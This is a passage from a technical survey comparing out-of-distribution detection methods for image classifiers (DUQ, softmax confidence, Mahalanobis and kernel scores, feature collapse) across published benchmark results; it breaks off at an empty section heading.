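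A method that works in two dimensions may not work on larger datasets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried an invertible extractor and a penalty on the features themselves, and both worked on two moons but not on larger image datasets. Ensembles failed on two moons despite a good record on many large datasets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this failure to the simplicity of two moons, which leads all the ensemble members to generalise in nearly the same way. A two-dimensional experiment can therefore refute the claim that a design always rejects distant inputs, but success in one is only weak evidence that the design will work on images.

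### Distance and ignorance

The ideal in all these experiments is low confidence far from the data. The DUQ paper's own example, the input (1, 1000), raises a doubt about this ideal, because the training data do not show whether the extreme second coordinate matters.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, which is not the same as testing whether the input comes from a different source. Differences in irrelevant features add to the distance and can hide differences in relevant ones. When they kept only the feature directions that best revealed one set of unfamiliar pictures to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, detection of other sets became worse. The directions that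 matter therefore depend on the unfamiliar inputs, which a designer may not know in advance.

Rocha and colleagues describe distant inputs whose correct answers the training data determine. Their task is to predict sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lie in one quadrant, between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the distant test points lie between 2.2 and 4 units from it. A search over formulas recovered the exact rule from the training data.

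The rule repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so some distant points must have the same value as points in the training region. At 3 units from the origin, x² + y² is 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84, so the training data determine the value there. At 2.5 units, which is closer to the training region, x² + y² is 6.25. Subtracting 2π gives −0.03, which is outside the range, so the training data don't determine the value.

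By this criterion, the answer is already determined for 56.3% of the distant test points. A detector based on distance to the nearest training point abstains on all of these points. It also ranks them as more doubtful than the rest, because their average distance is 1.16 units, against 0.82 for the others. Disagreement within an ensemble of six networks gave the same misleading ranking.

However, the answers are determined only for a model that has found the periodic rule. The training range covers 0.61 of a period, so the pattern never repeats in the data. The search could find the rule because its building blocks included sine, and without sine it returned a wrong formula. Rocha and colleagues stress that what the data determine depends on which rules are available to the model.

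The ensemble had not recovered the rule. Its error was 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the others, although the true value always lies between −1 and 1. Its members' disagreement was only about a quarter of the error, so it was far too confident. A rejector for this ensemble should reject both groups, as the distance detector does. The same detector would reject correct answers from a model that had recovered the rule.

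## Image benchmarks: does a kernel output reject unfamiliar pictures better?

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ, which has a kernel output, with softmax networks in two tests of OOD detection on images. DUQ did better than a softmax network on small pictures of clothing without any further measures, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse until they added the gradient penalty.

### DUQ's two tests

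Van Amersfoort and colleagues used two pairs of datasets, which they chose because both had been difficult for earlier detectors. In the first test, networks whose feature extractor had three convolutional layers were trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the unfamiliar pictures were handwritten digits from MNIST. In the second, an 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

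The table gives the AUROC, with the standard deviation across runs where reported. The last row shows a published method based on generative models, which estimate how probable a whole picture is.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ without a penalty | 0.948 ± 0.004 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| DUQ with a penalty | 0.955 ± 0.007 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
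| Five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
| Generative models | 0.994 | 0.930 |

On Fashion-MNIST, when one familiar picture was paired with one unfamiliar picture, the softmax network gave the unfamiliar one higher confidence about 16% of the time. The kernel output alone reduced this error rate to 5%. On CIFAR-10, the kernel output alone raised the error rate from 9% to 14%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 7%.

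Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the varied pictures within CIFAR-10's classes make feature collapse worse. If they are right, feature collapse would explain the difference. The kernel output would help when the features still separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, and hurt otherwise.

Two tests cannot establish this, because they use different networks and training lengths as well as different pictures. The results also include no softmax network trained with the same penalty, so some of the gain on CIFAR-10 might come from features that would have helped any output layer.

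That gain of 0.066 is about twice the larger of the two standard deviations, so it is probably not due to chance variation between runs. DUQ's lead of 0.021 over a single softmax network is less certain. DUQ trails an ensemble of five softmax networks by 0.006, which is less than the spread of either method. Larger ensembles scored slightly higher, at 0.941 for ten networks and 0.942 for fifteen.

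### Choosing the penalty and paying for it

The penalty made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. At the best weight, 0.05, it raised the AUROC by 0.007, about as much as the results varied between runs. A weight of 0.5 lowered the AUROC to 0.932, below the result without a penalty.

The weight is hard to choose because accuracy cannot guide the choice, and using the unfamiliar test pictures would be cheating. For Fashion-MNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose it using a third collection, NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters. They noted that the best weight for rejecting letters was also the best for rejecting digits. But in their table, weights of 0.05 and 0.5 tied on the letters, both with an average AUROC of 0.946. On the digits the same two weights gave 0.955 and 0.932, so the results on letters could not have shown which of the two was better for digits.

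For CIFAR-10 they measured how well the confidence separated the network's correct answers from its mistakes on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, without using any unfamiliar pictures. They found that weights that did well on this measure also did well on house numbers. They recommend this procedure because an engineer can always follow it. However, it assumes that a score good at flagging mistakes on familiar pictures is also good at flagging unfamiliar ones.

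The chosen weight, 0.5, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% (± 0.2) to 93.2% (± 0.4), or about a sixth more mistakes. A single softmax network reached 94.1%, and an ensemble of five reached 95.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, the weight did not measurably lower accuracy, and DUQ matched the softmax network at 92.4%.

DUQ's advantage over an ensemble is speed, mostly after training. Training DUQ with the penalty on CIFAR-10 took about as long as training five softmax networks. Once trained, DUQ was about 25% slower than one softmax network and about four times faster than five.

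### From a ranking to a threshold

Inputs far from every centroid should have kernel values near zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted these values and found that most CIFAR-10 pictures scored close to 1, while the house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range. With a perfectly even spread, a threshold of 0.5 would accept half of the house numbers, and a threshold of 0.9 would accept a tenth. The kernel output ranked the two collections well, with an AUROC of 0.927, but many house numbers were still fairly close to a centroid.

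Another test was closer to practical use. It mixed the familiar and unfamiliar test pictures, rejected a growing share of them, least confident first, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every unfamiliar picture as a mistake. SVHN has about 26,000 test pictures and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would score only 28% on their mixture without rejection. DUQ and the ensemble of five did about equally well on this mixture. DUQ did better on the mixture of clothing and digits, even though the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%).

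To keep these tests from being too easy, the networks all used batch normalisation with statistics from the training data. If a network instead normalises a batch of unfamiliar pictures by the batch's own statistics, a single unusual picture can make the whole batch easy to detect. A deployed system is unlikely to receive its unfamiliar pictures grouped together in this way.

### A repeat without the penalty

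Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, retrained DUQ and five other methods that need only one pass through one network. They used the same feature extractor for every method and averaged each result over five training runs. They set each method's regularisation to minimise the loss on held-out familiar data, which gave DUQ a penalty weight of zero. This criterion favours a small weight, because the penalty can make familiar data harder to fit and better rejection of unfamiliar pictures does not lower the loss.

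Their experiment therefore repeats the version of DUQ without the penalty. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.843 (± 0.016), close to the original 0.861. An ensemble of ten softmax networks scored 0.937, and SNGP, which uses spectral normalisation, scored 0.925. This supports the finding that a kernel output without the penalty does poorly on this pair, but the experiment doesn't test whether adding the penalty fixes the problem.

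Whether DUQ outscored the ensemble also depended on which unfamiliar pictures were used. With CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 other classes, DUQ scored 0.766 and the ensemble 0.758. With STL-10, DUQ scored 0.633 and the ensemble 0.875. The STL-10 result is hard to interpret because nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so a classifier that accepts an STL-10 photograph of a dog as a dog is correct.

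### Confidence on damaged pictures

Postels and colleagues focused more on degraded pictures that still belong to a known class. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise and motion blur, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five strengths, then measured whether confidence separated correct answers from mistakes. They call this calibration, although it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

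DUQ had an AUROC of 0.773 and an ordinary softmax network had 0.782, so the kernel output brought no benefit. The gap was wider on a second measure, based on how accuracy changes as less confident answers are included, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. DUQ scored 0.614 on this measure and the softmax network scored 0.708. The AUROC was 0.850 for the ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, and 0.673 for Mukhoti and colleagues' method, which fits one Gaussian per class.

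They suggest that an image's position in feature space reflects many things unrelated to whether the classifier's answer is right. A blurred picture of a truck can lie far from every class centroid and still be closest to the truck centroid. Rejecting it would lower this measure, even though its features are unusual.

DUQ also failed to train on two harder tasks, CIFAR-100 and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a scene. On CIFAR-100 the centroids became too noisy because each of the 100 classes has few pictures. Mukhoti and colleagues' method trained on segmentation, but its confidence became misleading in simulated driving scenes with fading light and rain. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones was 0.467, worse than guessing, while a softmax scored 0.854.

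### Does a stronger constraint help more?

If collapse is the problem, stronger protection against it should improve the results, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of this protection in small networks trained on MNIST, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They conclude that the strength of distance-preserving constraints does not correlate strongly with calibration. For DUQ, however, larger penalty weights went with worse confidence scores, with a correlation of −0.83 between the weight and the quality of the scores.

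This is evidence against using the penalty to flag mistakes on rotated digits. It is weaker evidence about rejecting unfamiliar pictures, because every test picture was a digit. Some of the mistakes are reasonable, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

Results for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST again showed that distance-preserving constraints had little influence on OOD detection. But these datasets are simple, and DUQ's original results already showed little benefit from the penalty on Fashion-MNIST. The collapse explanation predicts the largest effect where classes vary widely, so a weak effect on digits and clothing doesn't refute it.

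In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) also used harder image datasets to test a constraint. They used two methods related to DUQ, the Natural Posterior Network and DUE, a Gaussian process method from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021). They averaged each result over five random seeds.

The experiment compared feature extractors with no residual connections, with residual connections alone, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. In a two-dimensional example, the residual connections contributed most to preventing collapse. Using both improved OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of microscope pictures of tissue. The spectral norm limits of 4 and 5 were too loose for the bi-Lipschitz guarantee, so the experiment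 tests the constraint as engineers use it rather than the theorem.

This only appears to reverse DUQ's pattern, in which the harder collection gained more. The two studies agree about CIFAR-10, which is the harder task in DUQ's study and one of the easier ones in the other. A constraint seems to help on CIFAR-10 and to help less on collections with more classes or subtler differences, but neither study explains where the benefit ends.

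The constraint also made networks trained on grey digits less accurate at classifying coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues reason that it forces the features to preserve colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. Features that vary with colour make it easier to reject coloured digits but harder to classify them.

### The kernel matters less than the features

Charpentier and colleagues also changed the kernel. DUE's Gaussian process can use a Gaussian kernel or one with a heavier tail, such as the rational quadratic kernel, which falls off like a power of distance. In the proofs, the tail determines the distance at which confidence must drop. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, five kernels gave AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.762, averaged over five unfamiliar image collections. This difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

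Changing the extractor had a much larger effect. For the Natural Posterior Network, replacing an 18-layer extractor with a 50-layer one raised the average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.891. Pretraining on ImageNet also helped.

An average over all five unfamiliar collections hides large differences between them, and the individual results show that the theorems are a poor guide to ordinary pictures. The Natural Posterior Network, trained on CIFAR-100, perfectly rejected house numbers whose pixel values had been scaled far beyond the normal range, much like the magnified inputs in the proofs (AUROC 1.000). The same version scored only 0.650 on house numbers of ordinary brightness. It scored 0.289 on portraits of celebrities, which it usually rated as more familiar than its own test pictures. The portraits were not entirely new to it, because CIFAR-100 includes classes of people.

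### Tighter clusters

Collapse depends partly on how tightly training packs each class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this by training an 18-layer softmax network on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, an extra training term that penalises the distance between a picture's features and the centre of its class. The first term of DUQ's loss has the same effect. With centre loss, a measure of class compactness rose from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%.

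Rejection was worse with centre loss, with an average AUROC over three unfamiliar collections of 0.937, compared with 0.948 without it. The collapse explanation predicts a decrease, but the detector was not a kernel output. It measured the distance to each class centre, scaled by the covariance of the features, and a small extra network then combined this distance with two other scores.

Ray trained that extra network on 5,000 SVHN pictures and random noise, and two of the three test collections were also SVHN and noise. The SVHN test pictures were different, but the detector had already been trained on house numbers, so its lead over detectors trained without such examples is unfair. This overlap matters less for the effect of centre loss, because the versions with and without it had the same advantage. With centre loss, training the extra network on noise alone gave a slightly higher AUROC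 on SVHN (0.922) than training it on both (0.916).

A more serious weakness is that Ray trained the version without centre loss only once. Five runs of the version with it had average AUROCs from 0.921 to 0.945, so the single run's 0.948 is barely above the best of them. The evidence is better on the third collection, about 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures from classes unlike those in CIFAR-10, which played no part in training the detector. The single run without centre loss scored 0.908 there, while the five runs with it averaged 0.893 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

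Ray offers two possible reasons. Tight clusters may leave less room between classes, or they may make the covariance of the features hard to estimate. Only the lack of room would also affect a kernel output that uses plain distances.

### DUQ in comparisons from 2026

DUQ now appears mainly as one baseline among many, as in Ray's *Beyond a Single Signal* (March 2026). For that paper's image test, a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet turned 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures into features, and each baseline trained a small network on them. The anomalies were CIFAR-10 pictures with inverted brightness, a blur or a red tint.

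Ray's own detector, which combines up to nine scores, had the highest average AUROC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly across images and other data, so the DUQ-type output can have led on at most one. The images are an odd test of rejection because blurring a picture of a ship doesn't change its correct label. The red tint also applied only to odd-numbered classes. If the other half of the pictures stayed in that test set unchanged, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.75.

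DUQ did better at active learning in the benchmark that accompanies *probly* (November 2026). In this task, a network starts with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and its uncertainty scores determine which pictures people label next. Over nine rounds and five runs, DUQ, a single network, came close to the ensembles. But every picture in the pool came from CIFAR-10, so the task tests how well a network finds informative pictures among familiar ones rather than how well it rejects unfamiliar ones.

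The same benchmark tests those two abilities separately on ImageNet, with a 50-layer network. A single softmax network was highly competitive at rejecting likely mistakes on familiar photographs, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar pictures of textures and of wild plants and animals.

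## Experiments that separate the output layer from the features

DUQ and a softmax network differ in their features as well as their output layers, because each output layer trains its feature extractor differently. Comparing the two networks therefore cannot show how much the kernel contributes. Researchers can separate the two contributions by first scoring the same features in several ways, then fixing the scoring method and changing the features.

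### Dividing up the errors of a softmax

Pearce and colleagues scored the same features in several ways to find out why softmax confidence fails to detect unfamiliar images. They trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They report AUROC as a percentage.

One possible cause is saturation. If the logits are far apart, the computer rounds the confidence of many pictures to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank them. Pearce and colleagues tested for this by multiplying the logits by 0.1 before applying the softmax. The average AUROC stayed at 88.4, so saturation did not lower it in these networks.

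Two other possible causes are the open regions of a softmax, where it assigns high confidence to unfamiliar features, and overlap between the training classes. When classes overlap, some familiar pictures have middling confidence, so an unfamiliar picture with middling confidence does not stand out. To measure the combined effect of these two problems, the study also scored the features by their density, using a mixture of as many Gaussians as classes, fitted to the finished network's training features. Replacing the softmax score (the entropy of the class probabilities) with this density raised the average AUROC from 88.4 to 92.6.

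The density score still fell 7.4 points short of 100. Pearce and colleagues attribute this gap to feature collapse, which they call feature overlap. To illustrate this, they trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots. The network consistently mapped handwritten digits to the features of ankle boots, so it classified them as boots with high confidence.

| Training pictures | Softmax entropy | Density | Cost of the softmax score | Cost of feature collapse |
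|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. The published table gives 0.7 for feature collapse on CIFAR-10, but this must be a misprint for 10.7, since 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and the printed average of 7.4 requires the larger figure. The caption also names saturation as the dominant cause, although the figures show no contribution from it.

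How much of the shortfall comes from the softmax score and how much from feature collapse depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the softmax score accounts for most of the shortfall, so a better output layer could remove most of it. On CIFAR-100, feature collapse accounts for about nine tenths. DUQ's results partly fit this pattern, since its kernel output without the penalty helped on Fashion-MNIST but did worse than a softmax network on CIFAR-10. However, the density score, which is distance-like, still beat the softmax by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 when both used the same features. Training with the kernel may therefore have made DUQ's features worse.

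### How far to trust the subtraction

The division of errors assumes that the mixture describes the training features well. If it doesn't, some of the 7.4 points come from the score, and a better score could remove them. Pearce and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing many settings for the mixture and keeping those with the highest AUROC. They also tried another way of estimating the density, which did worse. However, choosing settings by AUROC requires unfamiliar pictures, which a designer may not have. The best possible score may therefore gain more than 4.2 points, and a designer may gain less in practice.

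Even the exact density of the familiar features is not always the best score, because the best score also depends on where the unfamiliar features lie. Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar ones. The classifier still could not fully separate them on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

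They then compared this ideal with the Mahalanobis distance, a common score that needs only familiar data. Its square is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new feature vector, μ is the mean of a class and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. The distance counts a shift for less in directions where the features normally vary more. A shift of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 1, but only 1 in a direction with variance 4. The score uses the class with the smallest distance.

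Li and colleagues restricted this distance to between 32 and 256 feature directions, which they chose using the unfamiliar pictures. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier, so their features did contain the relevant differences. A subtraction like that of Pearce and colleagues would still count the unrestricted distance's errors as feature collapse, so their 7.4 points may overstate the collapse.

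In other cases the collapse appears to be real. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing, and the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily in a plot. Training only required the network to tell cats from vehicles, so it didn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

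### The output layer also shapes the features

Scoring fixed features measures only the direct effect of the output layer. An experiment by Pearce and colleagues shows how large the indirect effect can be. They froze the weights of a softmax output in various arrangements, trained the rest of a small network on three classes of digits, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs.

When the frozen output weight vectors had equal lengths and evenly spaced directions, the AUROC was 98.9, close to the 98.6 of a network with trainable output weights. Three uneven arrangements gave AUROCs between 69.5 and 73.6. Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6% in every case. All these networks used softmax outputs and softmax confidence, so the type of output layer cannot explain the difference. But the frozen weights changed both the features the network learned and the confidence it assigned to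 given features, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Depth matters too. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC of softmax confidence kept improving.

They also tested features from pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large and varied collection. They fine-tuned (further trained) a network pretrained on ImageNet on one of five collections: satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The other four again supplied the unfamiliar pictures. The largest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 99.0, and the density score reached 100.0 after rounding. Saturation accounted for a loss of 0.3 points, the softmax's other errors for 0.2, and feature collapse for no measurable loss.

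This is encouraging, but the experiment changed other things besides the pretraining. The network had a different architecture, the pictures were larger, and a satellite image is easier to tell from a bean leaf than one small photograph is from another. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the same architecture would also have to be trained from scratch on these five collections.

### Kernel layers on frozen features

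Khanna and colleagues compared output layers more directly. They placed different classifiers on top of frozen pretrained feature extractors, so training could not alter the features. The extractors included CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without labels. The kernel classifier had four or five stacked layers and included the repair that stops distant inputs from being mistaken for the class at zero.

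The experiments used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar datasets into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and handwritten digits are far. The table gives the AUROC for near datasets, then for far ones. The last two rows give results for distances that need no kernel training.

| Score | CIFAR-10 with CLIP | CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 | ImageNet-1K with DINOv2 |
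|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 77.7 / 76.6 | 86.7 / 90.3 | 67.8 / 73.0 |
| Generalised entropy of the softmax | 89.2 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 97.9 | 70.2 / 75.2 |
| Kernel layers | 95.8 / 98.5 | 96.0 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 92.6 |
| Euclidean distance to stored class patterns | 94.7 / 99.1 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 83.6 / 94.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.7 / 97.8 | 98.3 / 99.2 | 83.8 / 96.3 |

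The kernel layers beat the largest softmax probability in all 16 comparisons, which covered four training collections, two extractors, and near and far pictures. Khanna and colleagues conclude that kernel layers are inherently better than linear ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The features were the same, so the gain must come from the output layer or how it was trained. The shape of the kernel may not be the cause, because the kernel layers learned to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, whereas a softmax normally learns with a loss that covers all the classes at once. The kernel layers were also less accurate on CIFAR-100, where they reached 85.3% with DINOv2 and the softmax reached 87.6%.

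Part of the gap comes from summarising the output by its largest softmax probability. This score's false positive rate was exactly 100% in 14 of the 16 tests, which suggests that the probability saturates at 1. OpenOOD's software treats unfamiliar pictures as the positives, so it sets a threshold to reject at least 95% of them. If more than 5% of the unfamiliar pictures have a confidence of exactly 1, the only such threshold also rejects every familiar picture.

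The generalised entropy uses the same softmax probabilities but depends on more than the largest one. On CIFAR-10 with DINOv2, it slightly outperformed the kernel layers. With CLIP, it closed 11.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between the softmax and the kernel layers on near pictures, and 10.4 points of the 21.9-point gap on far ones. On ImageNet-1K with DINOv2, it closed little more than 2 points of either gap. Summarising the softmax probabilities differently can therefore be enough on an easy task, but the kernel layers were still better on the harder one.

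The choice of extractor also mattered. When Khanna and colleagues put kernel layers on a frozen 18-layer residual network, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.9 for near pictures and 90.0 for far ones, both about 7 points lower than with DINOv2. On CIFAR-100 it was about 12 points lower. On ImageNet-1K, where the residual network had 50 layers, the difference was 4.5 points for near pictures and 6.0 for far ones, less than the difference between the kernel layers and the softmax. These results do not support a general rule that either the features or the output layer matters more.

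### Distances fitted after training

On ImageNet-1K with DINOv2, the relative Mahalanobis distance scored 83.8 and 96.3, well above the kernel layers. It scored higher than they did in 14 of the 16 comparisons and less than a point lower in the other two. Fitting it requires only the means and covariances of the training features. A designer with good frozen features can therefore get most or all of the benefit of a distance-based output without training one.

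The Euclidean distance is even closer to a plain kernel output, because a Gaussian kernel with a single length scale, centred on the same stored patterns, would rank the pictures in the same order. The Euclidean distance beat the trained kernel layers in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Khanna and colleagues point out that designers could also combine such scores with kernel layers.

A distance-based score can do worse than the largest softmax probability. With CLIP features on ImageNet-1K, the distance to the nearest training pictures had an AUROC of 57.8 on near collections and 61.1 on far ones, while the largest softmax probability had 65.0 and 69.8. The relative Mahalanobis distance did best, at 78.2 and 91.5. All three scores used the same features, so the differences come from how each score uses them.

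The relative version takes the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean, scaled by the covariance within classes, and subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the training features, scaled by their overall covariance. This removes variation that all the classes share, which helps with the irrelevant directions that Li and colleagues describe.

Subtracting the squared distance to the overall mean can also remove the closed decision region. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and each of the two features has variance 1 within each class. Over both classes together, the first feature has variance 2 and the second has variance 1. With distances scaled by the corresponding variances, the point (1, t) has squared distance t² to the nearer class mean and 1/2 + t² to the overall mean. The difference is −1/2 for every t, so the point (1, 1000),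 which an ordinary kernel would reject, gets the same score as the class mean (1, 0).

The same happens whenever there are more features than classes. With K classes and n features, at least n − K + 1 independent directions have no effect on the relative score. For CIFAR-10 and this DINOv2 model's 768 features, that is at least 759 directions. The score with the highest AUROC in that column of the table therefore accepts an unbounded region of feature space, so its success there cannot come from closed regions. Its high AUROC on ordinary pictures also doesn't show how it would perform on features much further out.

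Another variant has an open region for a different reason. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance, which makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better and improves detection. Because of this scaling, multiplying a feature vector by any positive number leaves its score unchanged.

### More trainable layers

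Even when the feature extractor is frozen, the layers trained on top of it can cause new feature collapse. Khanna and colleagues trained classifiers with one to four layers on CLIP features of CIFAR-10. As they added layers, the kernel classifier's AUROC rose slightly, while the AUROC of the ReLU classifier with a softmax output fell. They suggest that the ReLU layers may quickly map all inputs to the features of some training class.

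Saturation could produce the same trend, since extra layers can push the logits further apart without moving unfamiliar features onto familiar ones. Applying the same distance score to the features after each ReLU layer would help distinguish these explanations. If that score also got worse with depth, the layers would be losing information; otherwise, the problem would be in the softmax confidence.

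### Looking for collapse in pretrained models

Khanna and colleagues suspected that large pretrained models are less prone to feature collapse because they learn from more varied data and without a classification loss, but they could not find a comprehensive study of this. Later work gives indirect evidence that whether this is true depends on the model and the kind of unfamiliar picture.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six pretrained models without fine-tuning them. With a nearest-neighbour score, DINOv2 outperformed the others by a large margin. CLIP failed on some tasks that required distinguishing between similar classes, and in some cases pretrained features separated classes poorly.

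Larger models also make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 combinations of a frozen model and a task, across images and text. They compared two detectors: a single Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the features of all familiar inputs without class labels, and a small diffusion network that estimates how typical a feature vector is. With weaker models, the better detector varied by dataset. As the models grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them almost disappeared.

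With the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the diffusion detector had an AUROC of 94.3 for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, close to earlier results from fine-tuned models. Barkley and colleagues also plotted the Mahalanobis scores for the reverse task, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. In larger models the familiar features were more spread out, but the unfamiliar ones had moved even further from the centre, which is the opposite of collapse, at least for these images. Neither the diffusion detector nor the Mahalanobis detector was a softmax, so the results do not show that the choice between a softmax and a distance is unimportant.

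Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the geometry of features directly, but they studied neural collapse, which is different from feature collapse. In neural collapse, the features of each class's training pictures gather tightly around their mean, and the class means are evenly spaced. This definition doesn't cover where unfamiliar pictures land. They found that scores based on class prototypes, which resemble a kernel output, became more competitive as neural collapse increased. This result compares scores with one another, so it is compatible with Ray's finding that tighter clusters made detection slightly worse overall.

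They also used their measurements to guide the choice of a score. They trained a predictor on one architecture to recommend scores from the geometry of the training features, then applied it to another architecture. The recommendations reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. The method needs no unfamiliar pictures for the new model.

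*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring feature collapse. It studies classifiers trained on pictures of a single kind, such as satellite images. Recognising that a picture is a satellite image does not help such a classifier predict the label, because all its training pictures are satellite images. The paper proves that a network which keeps only the information needed to predict the label discards whatever identifies the kind of picture, if that information is independent of the class. Real networks do not compress their inputs so completely, so the proof describes an extreme case.

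Their experiments used the same nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features before and after fine-tuning. They held out a random third of the classes in each of ten collections, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 99.6 to 91.0 on pictures of an entirely different kind, but raised it from 65.1 to 75.8 on the held-out classes.

Fine-tuning therefore made one kind of unfamiliar picture harder to detect and the other easier. A distance-based output on frozen features would probably detect a chest X-ray among tissue samples but often miss a new type of tissue. That failure matters in the hospital example, where an unknown disease would appear in an otherwise ordinary scan.

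Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the lost information directly. Good detection shows that the features retain some information about the kind of picture, but poor detection could mean either that the features lost it or that the score fails to use it. On the fine-tuned features, for example, the Mahalanobis distance detected different kinds of picture with an AUROC of 93.4, compared with 91.0 for nearest neighbours.

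Their remedy uses both sets of features in two stages. The first rejects pictures whose frozen features are too far from those of the training data, and the second checks the rest using the fine-tuned features. With nearest neighbours in both stages, the AUROC was 99.0 on different kinds of picture and 73.9 on held-out classes.

The filter's threshold accepts 99% of the training pictures, so a few odd ones can make it too loose. This happened with a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop. Its threshold distance was nearly four times that for tissue samples, and Yang and colleagues left the collection out of the averages. With a fine-tuned residual network in the second stage, the false positive rate on different kinds of picture was 52.5%. Lowering the share of accepted training pictures to 98% reduced the rate to 27.9%.

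## Searches for inputs that receive false confidence

An AUROC or a false positive rate is an average over the unfamiliar pictures chosen for the test, and a different choice can change it greatly. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the best of 21 detectors for one large network wrongly accepted an average of 21.2% of the unfamiliar pictures in other collections, but 65.0% of those in the new one. Mahalanobis-type distances were the best or nearly the best detectors for every network, but no combination of network and detector got the false positive rate on the new collection below 64.4%.

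Even a harder test set contains only the images that somebody collected. A search alters an image step by step to raise the classifier's confidence, and can find failures too rare to turn up in a random sample. Hein and colleagues measured how well a digit classifier's confidence separated real digits from noise images. The AUROC was 0.998, nearly perfect, on the original noise. It fell to 0.031 after a search had adjusted the noise, which means the adjusted noise almost always received higher confidence than real digits.

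### Enlarging random noise

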